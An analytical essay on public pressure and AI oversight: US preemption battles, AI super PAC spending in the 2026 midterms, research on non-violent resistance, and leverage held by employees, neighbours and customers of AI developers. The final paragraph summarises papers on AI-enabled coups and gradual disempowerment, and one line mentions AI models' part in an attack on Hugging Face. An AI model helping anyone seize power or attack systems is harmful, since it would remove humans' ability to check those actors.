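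The company can also choose to lobby when the public is paying less attention. Few people will protest over the definition of a "serious incident" or the number of inspectors an agency may hire, and most of those who phoned their representatives will have moved on by the time officials settle such details. Those officials will hear mostly from the companies, just as the politicians Culpepper studied heard mostly from managers.

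Lasting supervision needs an organisation that keeps working when the public isn't paying attention. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas, found that medium-sized villages were much better at monitoring their shared forests than small or large ones. Monitoring forests is very different from overseeing AI companies, but the result suggests that steady monitoring may need a group large enough to share the cost and small enough to stay organised. A million petition signers are not such a group, although some of them might fund one.

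A campaign that has the public's attention for a few weeks can try to use it to create something permanent, such as an agency with inspectors and a legal right to see records. The preference for existing policy would then work against the companies, which would have to persuade Congress to abolish the agency. They could still try to weaken it through its annual budget, because cutting 20 inspectors would attract much less attention than a bill to close the agency.

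## Money and votes in the American contest over AI law

Congress has never passed a general AI law, so states have written their own. Since 2025, President Trump and much of the industry have sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. This put supporters of regulation in the unusual and easier position of defending existing laws. Both sides then spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, which makes the United States the closest test so far of whether votes can beat the AI industry's money.

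### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern spending, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on funding. His version offered states $500 million for AI development through a federal broadband programme but denied it to states that regulated AI heavily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Democrats said the wording would also let the government take back some of the programme's existing $42.45 billion. On 1 July, the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

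Much of the organised opposition to the ban came from other politicians, so the margin does not by itself show a public outcry. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May opposing the ban, and 17 Republican governors wrote to its leaders a few days before the vote. Child-safety groups and musicians also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. After that the provision had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the 99 votes overstate how many senators felt strongly about state AI laws.

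Nobody organised anything on the scale of the Wikipedia blackout. The attorneys general were more like one of Olson's small groups, because each stood to lose existing powers, had a staff of lawyers and could get a senator on the phone. Voters probably mattered indirectly, since most attorneys general are elected and few would want to explain why their state couldn't protect children from chatbots.

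Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors fiercely opposed this, and 36 attorneys general sent another letter. In early December, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

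On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money left over from the broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast had put that leftover money at $21 billion across all states and territories. The penalty was much the same as the one the Senate had rejected, but with far more money at stake.

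The main objections now came from lawyers. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections over the next year and notes that none of the administration's actions was a statute.

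Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024 before any court had decided whether Butler was right. The act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide who got things like jobs and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were only part of the reason, because Polis had signed the original act with misgivings and the legislature had already postponed it. But they made it harder to keep a law that some of the officials responsible for it no longer wanted.

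On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement says that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind the courts. EPIC commented that the FTC has no authority to preempt any state law.

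Opponents of preemption therefore did better when its supporters needed votes in Congress than when they could use lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. Few voters follow an agency's requests for comments. The officials who had stopped preemption in Congress could not stop a company from suing a state, and Colorado's case shows that a company may benefit from such a suit without winning it.

### Two networks of super PACs

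Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI networks, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Former members of Congress from both parties founded the other network, Public First, a few months later. It supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

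Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as collecting a huge sum, punishing candidates who want regulation, and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Such a group can succeed without winning many races, because a few well-publicised defeats may frighten everyone else.

Scripps News (2026) reported how much each network had raised. A Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit (2026) has the best count of spending and results.

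| | Leading the Future | Public First | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, as reported after the June primaries | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | Scripps News |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million | Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit; Public First's total is its own |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 | Bloomberg |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 | Bloomberg |
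| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him | Bloomberg |

Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that recorded $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. Part of the difference is probably money for state races and other activities, which the tracker leaves out. On any of these counts, the side that favoured regulation was not short of money. Both networks also spent far less than Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election.

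### The Bores primary

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) noted just after the vote that this was the only race so far in which the two sides had fought each other directly.

Bores lost on 23 June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1 percent to Bores's 35, according to figures that HR NEWS (2026) collected. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. That brought total spending for Lasher or against Bores to $18 million,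 more than Public First spent.

The result is also weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future kept one of regulation's best-informed supporters out of Congress, but voters chose another supporter instead.

The campaign seems to have failed as a warning to other politicians. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry, and Axios observed in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. If Culpepper is right that business does best when few people are watching, an $8 million advertising campaign is a poor way to pursue light regulation.

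Donors also lost some of their enthusiasm. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees objected, although he had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. That same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why the win rates mislead

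Leading the Future's candidates won about 85 percent of their races, and Public First's won about 59 percent. These percentages are weak evidence about whether the money changed anything.

A group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight in evenly matched races can expect about 43 of its 48 candidates to win even if its advertisements change no votes. On the same assumption, a group that backs 17 candidates in evenly matched races can expect eight or nine to win. Both networks' actual results are close to these figures.

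The important measure is how much a group improves each candidate's chances. If the second group's money raised those chances from 50 to 60 percent in all 17 races, it would gain an average of 1.7 seats, but its win rate would still look poor beside the first group's. Nobody can observe those chances directly, so measuring the effect would require comparing similar races with and without the money.

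Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe races. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31 percent of it on competitive races, according to HR NEWS, which cites The Intercept's figures. Sledge calculates that just 5 percent of direct spending across both networks went to contested general-election races.

Most of the money went to primaries, where the two networks spent a combined $50.7 million. That spending may have been worthwhile, because in a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Public First's affiliate spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI and narrowly won her primary. The money could well have decided such a close race. In a win rate, her November victory counts the same as that of a candidate who was never at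 risk of losing.

The counts also leave out candidates a group opposed, so Leading the Future's 41 wins do not include the defeat of Bores, its most expensive fight. Both sides can also claim the same politician. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First had advertised for him too, praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Donalds won and came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

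A donor may still have good reason to support a candidate who will win anyway. The politician may take the donor's calls, and members with safe seats often stay in Congress long enough to run committees. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the spending would "absolutely" pay off once the new Congress began.

The early signs from politicians backed by Leading the Future are mixed, though their votes will be better evidence than their statements. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support from the network, stressed innovation and competitiveness when Bloomberg asked about his views. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

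### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Yet in an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent had named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) compares the two NBC polls and favors the exit poll. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its own exit poll that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one.

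The polls asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. Suppose 100 voters all care most about prices, and 56 of them also consider data centers a major factor. A pollster who asks about each issue separately will report 56 percent for data centers, and one who asks for the single most important issue will report zero. The issues also overlap. Reason points out that people's main complaint about data centers is that they may raise electricity prices, so someone angry about them may well name "the cost of living" as their top issue.

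Politicians care most about how many people would change their vote. Even 3 percent could be enough in a close race, because every voter in 100 who switches from one candidate to the other moves the gap between them by two points. But voters can only switch over an issue if the candidates disagree on it, and in 2026 they often didn't. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers, and MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) describes both parties treating data centers as the enemy.

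The exit polls are weaker evidence about AI oversight, because opposition to data centers may not extend to it.

### Whether votes beat money

The industry's most expensive general-election campaign was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Bloomberg put the network's spending on her at $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

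But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI. CBS News (2026) found that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, and that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. The losses of Public First's own candidates support this reading. The group had announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans in Congress whom it considered sound on AI, and Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If AI had been the main reason for the swing, Republicans who favoured regulation should have done better.

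*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who campaigned against data centers and won, including the new governor of Texas. The list can't show what made them win, because many Democrats who said little about the subject also won. *Reason* mentions that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, but that may be because candidates in difficult districts were more willing to try the issue.

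This was also not a contest between ordinary people and wealthy donors, since Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supplied half of the money that Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised. Anthropic prohibited the use of its donations on elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves the group freer to spend the rest of its money on candidates.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from other donors it doesn't name. Two Anthropic researchers were among those who gave to the super PACs directly, and the largest direct donor was the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000. Leading the Future disclosed its super PAC's donors, but it also supports a non-profit that keeps its donors secret. Transformer finds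 it ironic that a group campaigning for openness at AI companies is less open than its opponent.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June, has a somewhat broader base of support that includes union members as well as AI safety researchers. It spent more than $1 million opposing a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The campaign group Demand Progress built a public website that tracks Leading the Future's spending, Common Dreams reported. Both groups are small compared with the two main networks.

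The best evidence that public pressure works is how politicians and donors acted before election day. Candidates in both parties turned against data centers within about a year. Donalds accepted the industry's help and then supported state rules. Leading the Future, which had set out to frighten politicians, put most of its general-election money into seats where it could make little difference. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group and would like this to be true, but several politicians the industry has helped are acting as if he were right.

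### What the new Congress can do

When Congress sits in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. A new preemption law that Democrats oppose is therefore very unlikely to pass. Passing stricter rules will be much harder than blocking preemption. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman has already reminded supporters of regulation. Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to send a bill to Trump, who could veto it. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

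Investigations are easier, since a committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey has promised to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats and outside groups want to examine subjects including AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. So far these are promises, and they compete with planned inquiries into chip exports, surveillance and Elon Musk.

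Democrats have not settled who will be in charge of AI policy in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he wants a joint committee with the House. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its rules. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

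Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, which gives them 30, and attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State officials did more than anyone to defeat preemption in Congress, so these gains probably strengthen the defence of state laws. They don't guarantee strict laws, since Colorado's Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law.

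## What non-violent movements have won, and what people can withhold from AI developers

People who want stricter AI oversight can march, strike, oppose building permits or cancel subscriptions without waiting for the new Congress. Many activists believe research has shown that success takes 3.5 percent of the population, but that figure comes from a study of attempts to overthrow governments and is of very little use in working out how to influence an AI company. The theory behind such campaigns, that powerful people depend on others who can stop cooperating, is more useful.

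### Campaigns to bring down governments

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They defined a campaign as a continuous series of observable actions with a political objective and recognisable leaders, which could last for days or years. Almost all the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. The study left out social and economic movements, including the American civil rights movement.

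A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and made a discernible difference to the outcome. By that standard, 53 percent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns that won major concessions but not their full aim were counted separately as limited successes.

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that more people are willing to join an unarmed campaign, and that a government risks losing its own supporters if it attacks unarmed people. Some of their statistics support this. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the non-violent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Large-scale disobedience by soldiers or police more than quadrupled a campaign's chances. The researchers expected non-violent methods to make such disobedience more likely, but they found no significant effect.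 They suggest that civil servants may have changed sides in ways that their measure missed.

They also acknowledge that the data are probably biased toward success, because a peaceful campaign that the police crush in its first weeks may leave no record. If another 50 non-violent campaigns failed early and went unnoticed for every 100 in the data, the success rate would be 35 percent instead of 53. About 100 missing failures per 100 recorded campaigns would bring it down to the rate for violent campaigns. Some failed violent campaigns must be missing too, since most of those listed came from a database of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

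Alexei Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) also argues that crowds in some supposedly peaceful campaigns threw stones and burned cars, and that this helped them win. Stephan and Chenoweth had admitted that many campaigns were hard to classify because they used both violent and peaceful methods or had violent and peaceful groups side by side.

Later versions of the data cover more campaigns, and the overall result has hardly changed. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that among 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, 51 percent of the non-violent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. Both rates were much lower after 2010, when fewer than 34 percent of non-violent campaigns succeeded and only 8 percent of violent ones did.

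Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves, though governments may also have learned to infiltrate and divide them. Average peak turnout fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Movements also came to rely too much on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and mass civil disobedience. A general strike shows how many people object, as a demonstration does, but it also deprives the government of something it needs.

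### The 3.5 percent rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth observed that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5 percent of the population took part in its largest single event. The figure counts only people at that event, not everyone who joined in over the years. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes how the figure spread through podcasts, newsletters and activists' websites. One organiser called it "kind of a golden rule".

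In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 drew nearly seven million, or about 2 percent. In Britain, the threshold would be about 2.4 million people. PauseAI's London march in February 2026 drew 300, or about one resident in 230,000.

The 3.5% rule has at least one exception. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, notes that the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Even a perfect record would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because few movements become that large. If 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

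Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb and notes that most successful non-violent movements never reached it. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much, and a movement usually needs them before it can draw such a crowd. People may also join because a government already looks likely to fall, in which case a huge turnout is partly a result of success. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, reports Chenoweth's further warning that the movements in the data grew before anyone had heard of the rule, so nobody knows whether it would hold for organisers who aim for the number and skip the years of preparation.

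Even so, the 3.5 percent rule would not be a threshold for changing what a company does. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, criticised the climate group Extinction Rebellion for applying it to liberal democracies, since the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocratic governments. AI companies differ even more from the original cases. They have customers and investors in many countries, so there is no obvious population to take 3.5 percent of. The fall of a government is also a single event, whereas a company has to keep cooperating with its overseers for years.

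The threshold could be too low or too high. Twelve million Americans could march against a developer without interrupting its work if none of them worked for it, supplied it or paid it. But a few hundred of the company's own researchers might be able to stop a training run.

### Rain on the Tea Party

It is hard to tell whether protests change anything, because large ones tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. A district with a big march might have voted the same way without it. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this problem.

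On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in hundreds of American towns and cities. Rain kept people away from some of them. Madestam and colleagues compared wet places with dry ones, adjusting for how likely rain was in each place at that time of year. After that adjustment, whether it rained was close to chance, so the comparison was almost like an experiment in which the rallies' sizes were assigned at random.

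Suppose the rally drew 1,000 people in a typical dry county and 500 in an otherwise similar wet one, and Republicans later won 2,000 more votes in the dry county. Dividing the 2,000 extra votes by the 500 extra protesters gives four votes per protester. This calculation is valid only if the rain affected the later vote through the rally alone.

Madestam and colleagues found that each additional protester added well over one Republican vote in the congressional elections of November 2010. Places with dry weather on the day of the rallies also developed stronger local Tea Party organisations, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. The rallies therefore seem to have persuaded or recruited people, not just shown what people already thought.

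Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* criticises this method, listing nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might also affect the outcome being studied. The objection is weaker here than for studies of rain on election day, because one wet day is unlikely to have affected an election 18 months later in many of those ways. But neighbouring towns share the same weather, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than the hundreds of rallies would suggest.

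The Tea Party also had advantages that AI campaigners mostly lack. Wealthy conservative groups helped to organise it, Fox News promoted it, and its supporters could back sympathetic candidates in one of the two main parties. The study is good evidence that a protest can have lasting effects if organisations are ready to take in the people who turn up.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is closer to the AI case, because it also tried to stop competitors from building something dangerous. In *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, written in 1980, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. Today's campaigners for an AI treaty also want any halt to be mutual.

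The campaign grew quickly. About a million people, roughly 0.4 percent of the American population, rallied in New York on 12 June 1982. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that year, and voters in nine of them supported it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

The resolution wasn't binding, and the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984, President Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. Neither superpower froze its arsenal, so the campaign failed by Stephan and Chenoweth's standard.

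It may still have changed a good deal. Reagan began to speak more about peace, and his administration opened talks on long-range missiles in June 1982. Congress later limited the number of new MX missiles and restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles.

Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who has written a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that public pressure in America and Europe pushed governments towards disarmament. Paul Lettow stresses that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, or to the military build-up that the protesters opposed. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that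 protest helped bring Reagan's administration into negotiations sooner.

Knopf's account seems the easiest to defend, because the talks opened at the height of the campaign, while the treaty came after it had faded. If he is right, a mass movement can get governments to negotiate even when it can't dictate the terms. The campaign did this mainly by worrying politicians. It took very little away from the weapons programme, and the missile factories kept running.

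### What Sharp thought rulers depend on

*The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp, sets out the best-known theory of why withdrawing cooperation works. A ruler cannot collect taxes, run railways or arrest people alone. He needs people to accept his authority, do the work, supply skills and materials, and punish those who disobey. If enough of them refuse, his orders have no effect, however much he owns. Sharp lists 198 methods of non-violent action, from petitions and symbolic protests to strikes and boycotts.

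Brian Martin, a sociologist sympathetic to Sharp, thinks the theory makes consent look too much like a personal choice. People obey partly because they have rent to pay, or because the organisation they work for would carry on without them. One worker who refuses may just lose their job, so people need to be confident that others will refuse too.

A movement's leverage also depends on whether the ruler needs the people who are protesting. Stephan and Chenoweth mention the idea that leverage shrinks when wide social or cultural differences separate a movement from its opponent. Bahrain is a similar case. Most of the protesters belonged to the Shia majority, while the Sunni monarchy recruited its security forces largely from other groups and could call in troops from Saudi Arabia, so it could manage without the protesters' cooperation.

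A simple formula captures most of this. If a group supplies a share s of what the target needs, a share q of the group stops, and the target can replace a share r of what it loses, then

$$\text{loss}=s\times q\times(1-r)$$

If researchers do 80 percent of the work on a new model, a quarter of them stop, and the company quickly replaces half of the lost work, it loses 10 percent of its progress (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). This loss doesn't depend on the group's share of the population, which could be tiny. AI developers depend most obviously on their employees, the places where they build data centers, and their customers.

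### Employees

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. After the board dismissed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. The employees used this leverage against the body responsible for overseeing the company, and many of them expected to sell shares that would have lost much of their value.

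In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

The largest recent action by employees was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from late July 2026. It warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of what followed, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy from 29 July has 1,171 signatures, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* soon reported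 1,224.

Many of the signatories were managers, including the head of Anthropic and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The companies were mostly welcoming too. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed that pacing might be necessary and hoped to contribute to work on it, while Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment.

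The companies could easily endorse the letter because the signatories didn't threaten to stop work or leave, and they addressed their request to the government. The letter also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi, who admires the letter, this wording let people sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found considerable disagreement in the signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

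Still, the letter may make stronger action easier later. An engineer considering refusing to work on a dangerous project needs to know that colleagues would also refuse, and more than a thousand of them have now signed a letter expressing concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

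The employees haven't got what they asked for. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation. The companies have moved a little. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and wants Congress to require it of every frontier developer.

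If a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about a sixth of the cycle. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check the delay. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

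It is also hard to say how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. Altman said in a podcast at about the same time that developers might have to slow down, citing that incident as a reason. Amodei had his own reasons for wanting a slower pace and signed the letter himself, so this was hardly a case of employees forcing their employer to act.

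### Neighbours

Local opponents of data centers have withheld more from AI developers than anyone else has. A data center needs land, planning permission, electricity and often water, and a town council or county board can usually refuse at least one of these. A few hundred residents can fill a council meeting, and the councillors know that those residents vote. The residents are also much less prone to the free riding that Olson described, because each of them expects to live with the noise and the electricity bills.

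Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked American data center projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the next three months. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

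The dollar figures overstate the opposition's power. They include the full announced value of each project, although most of the projects in the earlier count were only delayed. If a $10 billion project opens six months late, the developer loses six months of income and pays some extra costs, a loss that may be painful but is far less than $10 billion. A few enormous projects can also account for most of a total. Cancellations are better evidence, though some of those developers may also have had financial reasons.

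The companies have responded with concessions. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centers, to replace more water than it used, and not to ask for local tax breaks. These promises address neighbours' complaints but don't make developers easier to oversee.

Local opponents could try to connect their opposition with oversight, for example by pushing for a building permit to depend on independent safety tests. A county board would have trouble judging the quality of the tests, and the developer could look for a county that didn't require them. A state government would be in a stronger position, because moving a project to another state is harder for a developer than moving it to another county.

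### Customers

Customers can leave a chatbot more easily than they can give up a bank or a phone, because several competitors offer nearly the same thing. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US defence department, just after Anthropic fell out with the department over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, compared with a normal daily change of about 9 percent. Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's list of free apps. A campaign called QuitGPT, which had begun earlier, claimed more than a million supporters.

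Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans to the contract. This is probably the clearest case so far of customers influencing a frontier developer, although employees and civil-liberties groups had also objected.

The effect on OpenAI's income was probably small. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app each day, a rise of 295 percent means about four in 1,000 do. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and losing them may save the company some computing costs in the short run. Losing a million $20-a-month subscribers for a year would cost it $240 million, but signing an online pledge doesn't prove that someone had a subscription or cancelled it.

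Boycotts can work without reducing sales much. Brayden King, who studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005, found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention or when their reputation had recently been damaged. This finding fits the ChatGPT case better than an explanation based on lost subscriptions. It also suggests that customers have most influence over decisions that are easy to describe in a headline, such as a military contract, and little over what an evaluator may redact.

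Large business customers could ask for more. A bank or hospital group that refused to buy a model without an independent audit would withhold far more money than thousands of individual subscribers could, and its lawyers could write the condition into a contract. But it would mostly want to know whether the model was safe for its own use, rather than what happened during training.

### How developers can manage without them

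Developers can often replace what people withhold. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data center called Project Blue. Without the city water that annexation would have provided, the developer redesigned the project to need much less water and continued outside the city limits. That autumn, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area. Moving takes time and money, so local opposition still slows construction, but it has to succeed in many places to do more than slow it.

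Senior staff, at least, are harder to replace than sites, because few people know how to train a frontier model. But a researcher who resigns over safety may still have little effect on the employer, because many people at competitors and universities would take the job. Those who object most strongly to a company's conduct are also often the first to leave, which makes the remaining staff more compliant. The OpenAI letter of 2023 worked because nearly all the staff signed it at once and Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

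This dependence on people's cooperation may not last. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who tried to seize power have always needed help from many others, who could refuse. A leader who could give the same work to AI systems would no longer have to persuade those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and spending, and that they may serve those interests less well as AI replaces these contributions.

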